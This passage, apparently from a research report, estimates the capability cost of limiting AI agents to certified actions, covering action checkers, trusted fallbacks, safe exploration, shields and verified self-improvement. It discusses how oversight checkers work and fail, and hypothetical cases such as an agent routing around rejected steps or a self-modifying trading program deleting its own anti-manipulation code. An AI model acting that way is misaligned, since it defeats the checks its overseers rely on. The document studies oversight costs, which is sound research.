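Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes the agent had to see a result before it could tell that it needed another step. In several tasks, a specialist couldn't find data for the period or machine the user had asked about, so it returned data for a similar one. An ordinary agent could notice the substitution and ask again, but the fixed program had no step for this, so it answered a different question.

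Stronger models probably lose less because they foresee more of these problems. One of Fable 5's programs, written to find the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor, included a simpler version of a question in case the first version failed. If a plan must handle five possible problems, a planner that foresees each one 95% of the time will cover all five in 77% of tasks, and one that foresees each 99% of the time will do so in 95%.

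A count of rejected actions would not include this loss, because the plan lacks the step that would have completed the task. Better tool descriptions can reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact form of each tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it does not have access to. Most of that work is needed only once for each set of tools.

### Certified prefixes and a trusted fallback

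An agent that certifies only its next few steps can look at the results before it plans further. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on tasks such as charging a battery and scheduling power stations. An untrusted AI drafts several actions, and a trusted program simulates them and discards the first action that would break a physical constraint, along with every action after it. The program then decides how many of the remaining actions are worth running. If none are, a trusted solver chooses the next action.

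To decide how much to run, the program estimates $V(s)$, the cost of finishing the job from state $s$ if the solver took over. It accepts the longest safe opening section, or *prefix*, whose cost $c$ satisfies

$$c + V(s') \le (1+\tau)\,V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the prefix and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. For example, suppose that finishing would cost 100 from the present state and 70 after the prefix. With a tolerance of 4%, the prefix may cost up to 34. The estimate of $V$ comes from a learned model and may be wrong, but such an error can only waste money. The exact simulation alone decides whether an action is permitted.

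Without the check, plans from the model Gemma-4-12B violated a constraint in 98% of battery runs. With the check, there were no violations, and the system called the solver 67% less often than if the solver had chosen every action. Qwen3-8B's plans broke no constraints, but without the check they cost 35% more than the solver's. With the check, the extra cost was 3.2%. The restricted system did better than the same AI without restrictions because the check removed expensive plans as well as forbidden ones.

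On the power-station task, Qwen3-8B's drafts made the system 2.96 times as fast as the solver in the average run, at an extra cost of 2.1%. The speedup in total running time over all 50 runs was 2.02 times. Both speedups are relative to a slow but trusted solver, and an unrestricted AI that never called the solver could be faster still.

In the formula, the solver raises the recovery rate to 1. It can always supply a permitted action, even when the draft is useless, so rejections slow the system but never stop the task. This works only if the trusted fallback can already do the whole job and someone can state the constraints exactly. Power scheduling meets both conditions, but writing software for an unfamiliar customer meets neither, so a rejected agent there might have to stop.

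### Checking what an agent remembers

Agents that work for weeks act on stored facts that may no longer be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built a checker that selects which of these facts an agent should verify before acting. For example, an agent might use a stored address to send routine documents but verify it before sending an expensive parcel.

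Suppose there is a 5% chance that the address is out of date. Refusing to send the parcel costs £10, and a check of the address costs £1 and is right 90% of the time. If the agent minimises its expected loss, the best choice depends on how much a wrong delivery would cost:

- Below about £53, send the parcel without checking.
- Between £53 and about £1,520, check first, and send it only if the check confirms the address.
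- Above £1,520, refuse without checking.

At the top of the scale, where the parcel is very valuable, the check is useless. Even after it confirms the address, there is about a 0.6% chance that the address is wrong, and that risk is worse than refusing. A certified-only agent is at the extreme end of this scale because it may not risk the harm for any benefit, so it must refuse whenever it can't get proof.

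In the main test, overall task success rose from 68.2% without checking to 73.9% with it, although only 44% of cases ended with the agent taking an action that the checker had approved. The researchers had deliberately changed facts after the agent stored them, and about two-thirds of the actions it first proposed would have been harmful. The checker blocked all of these and approved the rest. After feedback, the agent sometimes found a better action, and in 32% of cases it finished without needing an approved action.

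The results were worse when Wang and colleagues applied the core of the method to a different set of simulated apps. The checker let through only 70.5% of the harmless actions, and task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Harmful actions also fell, from 19.0% of cases to 7.9%. Checking everything reduced them slightly further, to 6.3%, but cut task success to 11%. Choosing which facts to verify therefore let the agent complete many more tasks.

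### A paired test of the loss

A useful test would run the same model on the same harmless tasks with the checker on and off. The unchecked agent should complete most of the tasks, because an agent that already fails four times in five, as in much of the verifier-tax study, has little capability to lose. The tasks should vary in length, and both versions should have the same tools, planner and time limit. The checked agent must not be able to get an action approved just by repeating it.

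Suppose 1,000 tasks gave these results:

| | Completed with checker | Not completed with checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed without checker** | 640 | 90 |
| **Not completed without checker** | 20 | 250 |

Success falls from 73% to 66% when every action is checked. The margin of error on this 7-point loss is about 2 points because both versions attempt the same tasks. It would be about 4 points if each version had its own random set of 1,000 tasks. Only the checked agent completed 20 of the tasks, which shows that some differences are luck and that a checker sometimes helps.

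As in the test for ordinary programs, someone other than the checker has to judge which rejections were false. It also helps to run the tasks a third time, in a simulated environment, with the checker recording its verdicts but not enforcing them. This run shows how often the checker would reject the agent's ordinary behaviour, before the agent adapts to rejections. It also separates the tokens spent on checking from those the agent spends finding another way to do a task after a rejection.

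Recovery should be measured against what the agent could do without the checker. Among the tasks in which the checker wrongly rejected at least one action,

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{tasks completed with the checker on}}{\text{tasks completed with the checker off}}$$

If the agent completed 240 of 300 such tasks without the checker and 160 with it, this rate would be 67%. Dividing 160 by 300 would give 53%, but it would count the 60 tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway as losses caused by the checker. A task may include several rejections, so $r_{\text{task}}$ can be lower than the recovery rate for a single step.

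The test should also include tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule, and count how many it completes safely in each version. Otherwise the checker would seem to reduce capability whenever it stopped a success that depended on breaking a rule. Token counts should include both failed and successful tasks, and the report should give the highest counts alongside the average. Sah and colleagues found that GLM-4-9B used about 130,000 tokens in an average airline conversation with one checker, but more than 355,000 in the 5% of conversations that used the most.

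Results for tasks of different lengths would show whether the compounding formula holds. If long tasks get through the checker much more often than the formula predicts, the rejections probably cluster in a few types of work, and improving the checker there could recover most of the loss. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with each new generation of models before converting the loss into months of lag, because the plan-first results suggest that stronger models lose less under the same restriction.

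## Learning and self-improvement when only certified steps are allowed

A model may never acquire some abilities because nobody could certify the steps towards them, and running one trained model with its checker on and off doesn't measure this loss. To measure it, researchers would have to train two copies of an agent with the same budget, restrict one to certified steps throughout training, and then test both with the checker on. If the freely trained agent completed 66% of the tasks and the other completed 50%, restricting learning would have lowered the score by 16 percentage points, on top of whatever the checker blocks afterwards. No one appears to have run this test on an advanced AI. The available evidence comes from small systems that learn under a safety rule, and from mathematical results about agents that ask for help or rewrite themselves.

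### Exploring from a known safe point

SafeOpt is a method for tuning a machine by experiment without trying unsafe settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes using it to tune the controllers of small drones. Engineers start with a setting they know to be safe, and after each experiment the method estimates which other settings are safe too. It then narrows these to the settings that might beat the best one so far or show that more settings are safe, and tries the one whose performance is most uncertain.

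The simplest way to certify new settings relies on a limit to how quickly safety can change. Let $s(x)$ be the safety margin at setting $x$, where anything below 0 is unsafe. If the margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit, every setting within a distance of

$$r = \frac{s(x)}{L}$$

is also safe. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) builds its safe region from this rule.

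Suppose a chemist can add between 0 and 5 grams of an ingredient to a mixture, and amounts between 2 and 3 grams explode. The chemist knows only that the safety margin is 2 with none of the ingredient and changes by at most 4 per gram. The first certificate has a radius of $2/4 = 0.5$ grams. A test at 0.5 grams finds a margin of 1.5, which certifies another 0.375 grams. If the margin keeps falling at the same rate, each test covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the danger, so the safe region reaches about 1.92 grams after 10 tests and never gets past 2. If the chemist had known that the margin changes by only 1 per gram, the first measurement would have certified everything up to 2 grams.

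Now suppose that the best mixture below 2 grams yields 10 units of product, while 4 grams would yield 15 and is harmless. The chemist will never make the 4-gram mixture, because every certified step starts from a certified point and none can cross the gap. A third of the achievable yield is lost. A second known safe point beyond the gap would solve the problem. So might a second ingredient that suppresses explosions, because the chemist could add it, increase the first ingredient to 4 grams, and then gradually remove the suppressant.

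The same limit applies to the full method. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), such methods converge to a point that safe steps can reach from the starting region. The optimality theorem in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also covers only reachable settings. The StageOpt variant first expands the safe region, then searches it for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports that StageOpt chooses noticeably better settings than SafeOpt. But StageOpt expands the region in the same way, so the same gap would stop it.

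In practice, the certificates are also weaker than proofs. SafeOpt estimates safety statistically and approves a setting if the estimate stays above the threshold after subtracting a multiple of its uncertainty. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that most applications set this multiple to a round number such as 2 or 3. If errors are normally distributed, a setting right at the cutoff has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe with a multiple of 2, and about 0.1% with 3. A larger multiple is safer but leaves a smaller region to explore.

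### Shielding a learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. A *shield* is a program that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two designs. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace only the unsafe actions.

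A shield can make learning easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with shields of varying strictness and agents trained without one, averaging five runs for each. In one task the agent had to cross slippery ground without falling into lava, and in another it had to avoid an adversary. The shield for the second task assumed worst-case behavior from the adversary. The researchers found that this shield let the agent learn the task itself instead of discovering by trial and error how not to get caught.

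But a shield can also lower the best reward an agent can reach. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points minus 1 for each step, and falling into lava scores 0. A short route along the edge takes 10 steps, each with a 1% chance of slipping in, and a safe route takes 30 steps. On average the short route earns

$$0.99^{10} \times 90 \approx 81$$

points and the safe one earns 70. A shield that forbids any risk costs the agent 11 points per trip, however long it trains. One that allows a 1% risk per step costs nothing, but the agent falls in on almost one trip in ten. An agent that may run only certified actions has to accept the lower score.

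A shield also needs a model of the environment. In the 2026 experiments, the environment was itself a small program, so a single command could generate the model, and a program computed the shield once before training. For a hospital or a market, someone would have to build a cautious model, and the shield would then block every harmless action that couldn't be proved safe using that model.

### Learners that ask for help

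SafeOpt needs a limit on how quickly safety changes, and shielding needs a model of the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent with no such knowledge can't learn safely by itself. Any untried action might turn out very well or disastrously, and the agent can't tell which without information from another source, such as a mentor.

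*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. The agent keeps a large collection of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold $\beta$, say 95%, then follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It can also let a mentor choose. It tends to do this when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more reward than its own worst case, and always does when that worst case is zero.

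This pessimism protects against disasters that nobody has defined. For any event that has never happened, within a broad class, the collection includes a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's experience can't distinguish this model from the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, any plan that causes the event immediately looks worthless, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event by its own choice is at least

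$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave this gloomy model at the start. If that was one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.999999%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

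The guarantee puts no limit on how long any of this takes, so the agent could do worse than its mentor for an arbitrarily long time. It also doesn't ensure the best achievable performance. The argument about unprecedented events applies equally to good ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster would also avoid an equally simple new kind of success, unless the mentor took the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The agent is practical to compute only when its models are very simple. The agent may also run any model, including detailed models of people, so this approach doesn't protect against mindcrime.

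How often such a learner must ask depends on how much one answer reveals about other situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections with two possible actions in each, and the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and about half of its guesses will be wrong. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

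$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{450{,}000} \approx 0.00001$$

The rate of asking can fall safely if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this result to environments where mistakes are permanent. Their agent approaches the mentor's average reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on its requests over $T$ steps grows in proportion to

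$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table shows what this means if we ignore the constant factors in the bound.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million steps spent asking | How many times longer the run must be to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million |
| 100 | 93% | about $6 \times 10^{60}$ |

These are upper limits, so an agent might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent some data before it starts could improve the bound significantly. But the agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do. The theory doesn't yet guarantee a learner in a complex environment much independence from its mentor.

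### Proving that a change is useful

An agent can also learn by changing its own program. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the proof has to show that

$$U(\text{switch now}) > U(\text{keep searching})$$

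where $U$ is the expected value of the machine's future according to its goals. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so any change it makes is the best available choice, provided its assumptions about the world are correct.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing, arguing that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, but it could confuse the agent if its language model isn't used to working that way.

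The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a simple Python program that gives a fixed language model two tools. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tries each new agent on 10 coding tasks, then tests the more promising ones on up to 200. Any agent that still runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

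After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by current standards. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. For instance, the agent learned to view files by line and to make several attempts before choosing the best. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

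The archive was important to this success. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a new agent scored lower than its parent but later led to one that beat all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both agents. A Gödel machine could in principle count such later gains, but it would have to prove them in advance.

Zhang and colleagues abandoned proof for a reason that concerns usefulness, not harmlessness. Suppose a trading program deletes the code that stops it from manipulating prices. This might provably increase its profits, and a Gödel machine that valued only profit would then make the change. Renaming a variable, by contrast, is easy to prove harmless but has no use. An agent that may run only certified computation needs proof that a change is harmless, but it can test whether the change helps. Such proofs are already practical for some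 harms. For example, a compiler can check that a new tool uses only permissions the agent already has.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran each new version in a sandbox, with time limits and human monitoring, and its designers found no harmful behaviour. Where a sandbox can't contain the harm, each version would have to be certified before it first runs. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with two rounds in progress at a time. If each of the 80 new agents had first needed a day of checking, also two at a time, the run would have taken about 54 days. The old version could keep working during the checks, so only improvement would slow down.

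### Stricter tests for accepting changes

Requiring more evidence doesn't always slow an agent's progress. A simple self-improving system keeps any change that raises its test score, but a score can rise by luck, especially when the system reuses the same test questions. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that 45.59% of the changes accepted this way were no better than what they replaced. Their method, TRUST, accumulates evidence question by question and accepts a change only when the total passes a threshold. It reduced the share of such changes to 2.78% and produced the largest average final gain, 24.84 percentage points, because the agent rarely lost earlier gains.

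More cautious rules can reject too many good changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical evidence, and describes a trade-off between mistaken changes, missed improvements and the resources needed for checking. All these tests measure performance, so they would detect harm only if the score included it.

A checker that wrongly accepts 0.1% of harmful changes has a 63% chance of accepting at least one if it reviews a thousand of them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an agent that improves indefinitely. Over all future changes, the checker's chances of accepting a harmful change must add up to a finite total, while its chances of accepting a real improvement must add up to infinity. A learned checker can meet the first condition by becoming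 steadily stricter, but it may then reject so many improvements that the agent stops getting better. A sound checker meets the first condition automatically because it never accepts a harmful change, but it must still keep approving useful changes to meet the second.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can certify in advance that a general AI will stay safe as it changes itself. If a rule of self-modification can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, then no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next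 change, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and each new version answers at most one input. Every safe system then becomes unsafe at the next step, so predicting whether the next version will be safe is trivial. The program that solves a puzzle and then opens the safe gives a sound argument for the first part of the conclusion. Suppose the current version only prints a puzzle, and the next version tries to solve it and opens the safe if it succeeds. The current version is clearly harmless, but no algorithm can tell for every puzzle whether the next version will be.

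As with single programs, the agent can avoid proposing such changes. A fixed barrier around the part of the system that changes could prevent every version from opening the safe, and the system could then keep learning under a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if the permitted changes are restricted enough, though the system would lose some self-improvement, and says the theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judging which changes are useful. No procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else, but a perfect procedure is possible when the evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposed changes is finite.

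Some practical evidence suggests that a safety property can survive changes to a system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose developers automatically checked, before each release, that no action could bypass its safety controls. The property held through six further releases, one of which added a capability without needing any new safety condition. The check covered a limited model of the system, so it didn't prove that the real system was safe in every situation.

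A barrier of this kind works for harms that an engineer can define as forbidden actions. It allows an agent to improve its tools, instructions and methods, which are the parts the Darwin Gödel Machine changed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the language model itself to future work. A strict rule would probably sacrifice the most capability there, because retraining can change everything the model does, and current methods can certify the resulting network only against the simplest harms. If the rule covers the computation itself, as Yudkowsky proposed, the training run needs a certificate as well. The agent might then become very good at using its existing model but never be allowed to replace it.

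## Turning the losses into a lag behind unrestricted rivals

An agent limited to certified computation may complete fewer tasks, use more tokens and human labour, be released later, and never learn some skills. To judge whether it could compete, a developer has to put these losses on one scale. The total is the agent's *alignment tax*. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, includes developer time, computing power and lost performance in the term, as well as money. Aligning a system means roughly making it do what people want. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, alignment would remove all of the system's performance, as it would if an agent's checker approved no useful computation.

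### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned version. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

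Leike's example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He roughly guesses that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months the first time. By 2022 OpenAI could do it in three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code. Most of the development cost also didn't depend on the model's size.

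Some of the effort of certification would behave the same way, because a safety policy and a checker can be reused for every later task. Rejected work and overhead recur with each task, so for a widely used agent they would probably matter more than that initial effort.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power needed to win back the lost performance. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one attempt on the rest, it uses

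$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

times as much computing power, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

### Cost per completed task

Suppose a certified-only agent completes 80% as many tasks as the same model without restrictions, and each attempt uses 2.6 times as many tokens. That multiple is within the range that Sah and colleagues measured for checked customer-service agents. If tokens are the only expense, each completed task costs

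$$\frac{2.6}{0.8} = 3.25$$

times as much. The failed attempts are in this figure because somebody has to pay for them too.

One-off expenses need another term. Let $q$ be the number of tasks completed as a share of the unrestricted number, $h$ the cost of an attempt as a multiple of the unrestricted cost $A$, $D$ the one-off cost of specifications and proofs, and $n$ the number of attempts over which the developer can spread it. The cost multiple is then

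$$\frac{h + D/(nA)}{q}$$

If an unrestricted attempt costs £1 and the specifications have a one-off cost of £1 million, the multiple is 4.5 over a million attempts. Over 100 million attempts it is about 3.26, because the one-off cost hardly matters at that scale.

The figure of 3.25 applies only if a completed task can stand in for one that failed. A company with a long queue of similar invoices might accept that substitution, but a company that needs one particular contract analysed gets nothing from the analysis of others. If the checker rejects the same step every time, trying again won't help. Leike's measure then has no finite value for that task, because no amount of extra computing power can restore the lost performance. The share of tasks completed therefore has to be reported alongside the 3.25.

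Researchers could measure both with the same kind of paired test as for checked actions, but with every restriction turned on at once. They could then raise the restricted agent's budget until it matched the unrestricted agent or stopped improving. If it caught up, the extra spending would be its performance tax in Leike's sense. If it stopped improving first, the remaining gap would be lost capability that more spending couldn't recover.

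### Why losses from separate studies don't combine

Multiplying published figures together can't replace this experiment, because the figures don't show how much the losses overlap. Suppose checking actions loses 20% of tasks in one study, and planning in advance loses 20% in another. An agent under both restrictions would complete 64% of the tasks if the losses were independent, 80% if both restrictions stopped the same tasks, and 60% if they stopped entirely different ones. The models and tasks also usually differ between studies.

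Restrictions can also make each other worse. Dantas and colleagues point out that the verifier tax compounds with mistakes in turning written rules into formal ones. When a formal rule is too strict, it blocks a legitimate route and the agent looks for alternatives, some of which are unsafe in an ordinary system. A sound checker would stop the unsafe ones, but the agent would still face more rejections than either study counted.

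Losses can also overlap within one model. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, shows mathematically that when two capabilities depend on similar internal features, their combined loss can be smaller than the sum of their separate losses.

Overheads need the same care, because each applies to a different part of an agent's costs. If running programs makes up 10% of those costs, a sandbox that makes programs take 50% longer raises the total by only 5%. Replacing the model with a readable sparse one would multiply the computing power needed for every token the agent writes by an estimated 100 to 1,000.

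### Matching the restricted agent with an older model

*Capability lag* is the number of months since an unrestricted system first reached the restricted system's performance. Researchers can measure it directly by giving older unrestricted models the same jobs until one does about as well as the restricted agent. If the best match came out seven months ago, the lag is seven months. The tools, time limit and budget have to be equal, or researchers may mistake the effect of the restricted agent's extra spending for ability.

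A second method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A restriction that lowers an agent's score by 7 points therefore costs about

$$\frac{7}{14} \times 12 = 6 \text{ months}$$

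Claude Fable 5 makes it possible to try both methods on a real restriction. On topics that its safeguards block, users of Anthropic's apps usually get answers from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7 on the index, while Fable 5 scored 162.5 at its release on 9 June 2026. The first model to reach Opus 4.8's level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 on 5 March, so the matching method gives a lag of about three months. The difference of 4.8 points gives about four months on the index. The answers differ partly because new models arrive in jumps while the trend is a straight line. (GPT-5.4 Pro had safeguards of its own, so it was unrestricted only in the sense that nobody had to certify its computation.)

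Neither figure is precise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Opus 4.8 is 155.6 to 159.8. The first model to reach the bottom of that range came out on 5 February, and the first to reach the top came out on 23 April. The lag could be anywhere from seven weeks to four months, before allowing for errors in the other models' scores.

This lag applies only to blocked requests. The safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, so if a blocked session lost 4.8 points and every other session lost nothing, the average loss would be under a quarter of a point, or about six days of progress. That average would not describe the loss for a security researcher whose requests are nearly all on blocked topics. The general index may also understate the loss on hard work. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models grows with the length and complexity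 of the task.

A delay before release adds directly to the lag. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. Some of that time went into building a better model, so the three months are an upper limit on the delay that safeguards caused. If certification lowered an agent's score by 7 points and delayed its release by three months, the agent would be about nine months behind when it came out.

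Higher running costs are harder to express in months, because a restricted agent may be as able as its rival but cost more. One approach is to find how long ago the same ability cost that much. If the price of a given level of ability halved every six months, for example, costing 3.25 times as much would correspond to a lag of about ten months. Prices don't fall that regularly, and a buyer might prefer an old price to an old model, so it's best to keep lags in price and ability separate.

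### What the index can't convert

Percentage points on a benchmark are not equivalent to points on the index. Opus 4.8 was 4.8 index points, or four months, behind Fable 5. When Fable 5 came out, an Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that it performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other leading models, apparently on individual benchmarks. Reading those as index points would put Opus 4.8 between 9 and 17 months behind.

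The two scales differ because the ability a benchmark point represents depends on the model's current score. Scales of this kind are commonly based on an S-shaped curve relating scores to ability. On such a curve, going from 97% to 99% takes about as much added ability as going from 50% to 75%. So the 21.6 percentage points that agents lost when they had to plan without seeing their data can't be converted into an 18-month lag by dividing by 14. To estimate the lag, researchers would have to run the restricted agent on the index's own benchmarks or use the matching method.

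Percentages of an index score are meaningless too. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while Epoch AI's figure in November was 169. A revision of that size equals more than two months of lag, so both scores in a comparison must come from the same edition of the index.

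A certified-only agent would also be much better at some kinds of work than others. Ordinary models are already somewhat uneven. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the older Fable 5.1's 167. An agent that may not run detailed models of people could match the best models at mathematics and be years behind at negotiation. No older model would have that profile, and a single average lag would describe neither kind of work, so a buyer would learn more from a separate lag for each.

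The lag also depends on how fast models improve. Models without explicit reasoning improved by only about 6 points a year, and at that pace a 7-point loss would have been a lag of 14 months. If AI development speeds up, the same loss will mean a shorter lag, but a rival will also be able to do more with each month of lead.

Finally, developers can change a restriction after someone has measured its effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* observes that a score for Fable 5 with its classifiers can go out of date because Anthropic can retune them at any time, and that a score without them describes a model the public can't use. An estimate of a certified-only agent's lag would therefore need to include the date and version of its checker.

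### How far apart the leaders are

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the index, 5 points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. That lead equalled about four months of progress at the usual rate. By 17 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

If certification had lowered Fable 5.2's score by 7 points, the model would have been released with a score of 167, already behind GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, it would have been 7 points behind the leader. A developer can't count on having a large enough lead to offset that loss. In June, Fable 5 led the next-best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.8 points, or about 20 days.

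The eight days also show that a lag in months doesn't predict how long a developer will stay behind, because a rival may have a stronger model nearly ready or may have nothing for half a year. When two models are this close, the probability that one is more capable than the other may be more useful. Epoch AI's new scoring method can estimate this probability, and Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Fable 5.1. The same method could compare a certified-only agent with its unrestricted twin to show whether a measured loss was larger than the noise.

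High index scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. A buyer may have little reason to prefer an unrestricted model for work that no model yet does well enough.

### Whether competition removes any large tax

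In *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano (2020) distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. A developer can accept the loss voluntarily, or governments and industry can arrange for everyone to accept it. Researchers can reduce the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align, or by transforming existing ones into aligned versions without losing much performance.

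Leike doubts that companies in a competitive market can accept much of a performance tax. If two companies have equally capable models and one accepts such a tax on some ability, customers who need that ability will move to the other. Software developers can easily switch between models, so he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious restrictions blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, although Leike acknowledges that they differed in other ways too. By this standard, an agent that costs 3.25 times as much per completed task could not compete.

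The market of 2026 looks more forgiving than that. In August, xAI released Grok 4.6 with an index score of 156.2, which OpenAI had reached six months earlier. A 7-point loss would produce the same lag, and xAI still thought the model worth releasing. Fable 5 had unusually tight safeguards for a public model, as the title of Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* suggests, but it still set a record on the index. Its developer could accept the restrictions partly because the underlying model was so strong.

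Buyers also differ in what they will pay for. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Yet Anthropic offers a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), presumably because it expects some customers to want it. Customers might pay a similar premium for a certificate that an agent can't overspend their budget or leak their records.

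Some safety work even makes a model more useful. In tests on prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had been trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

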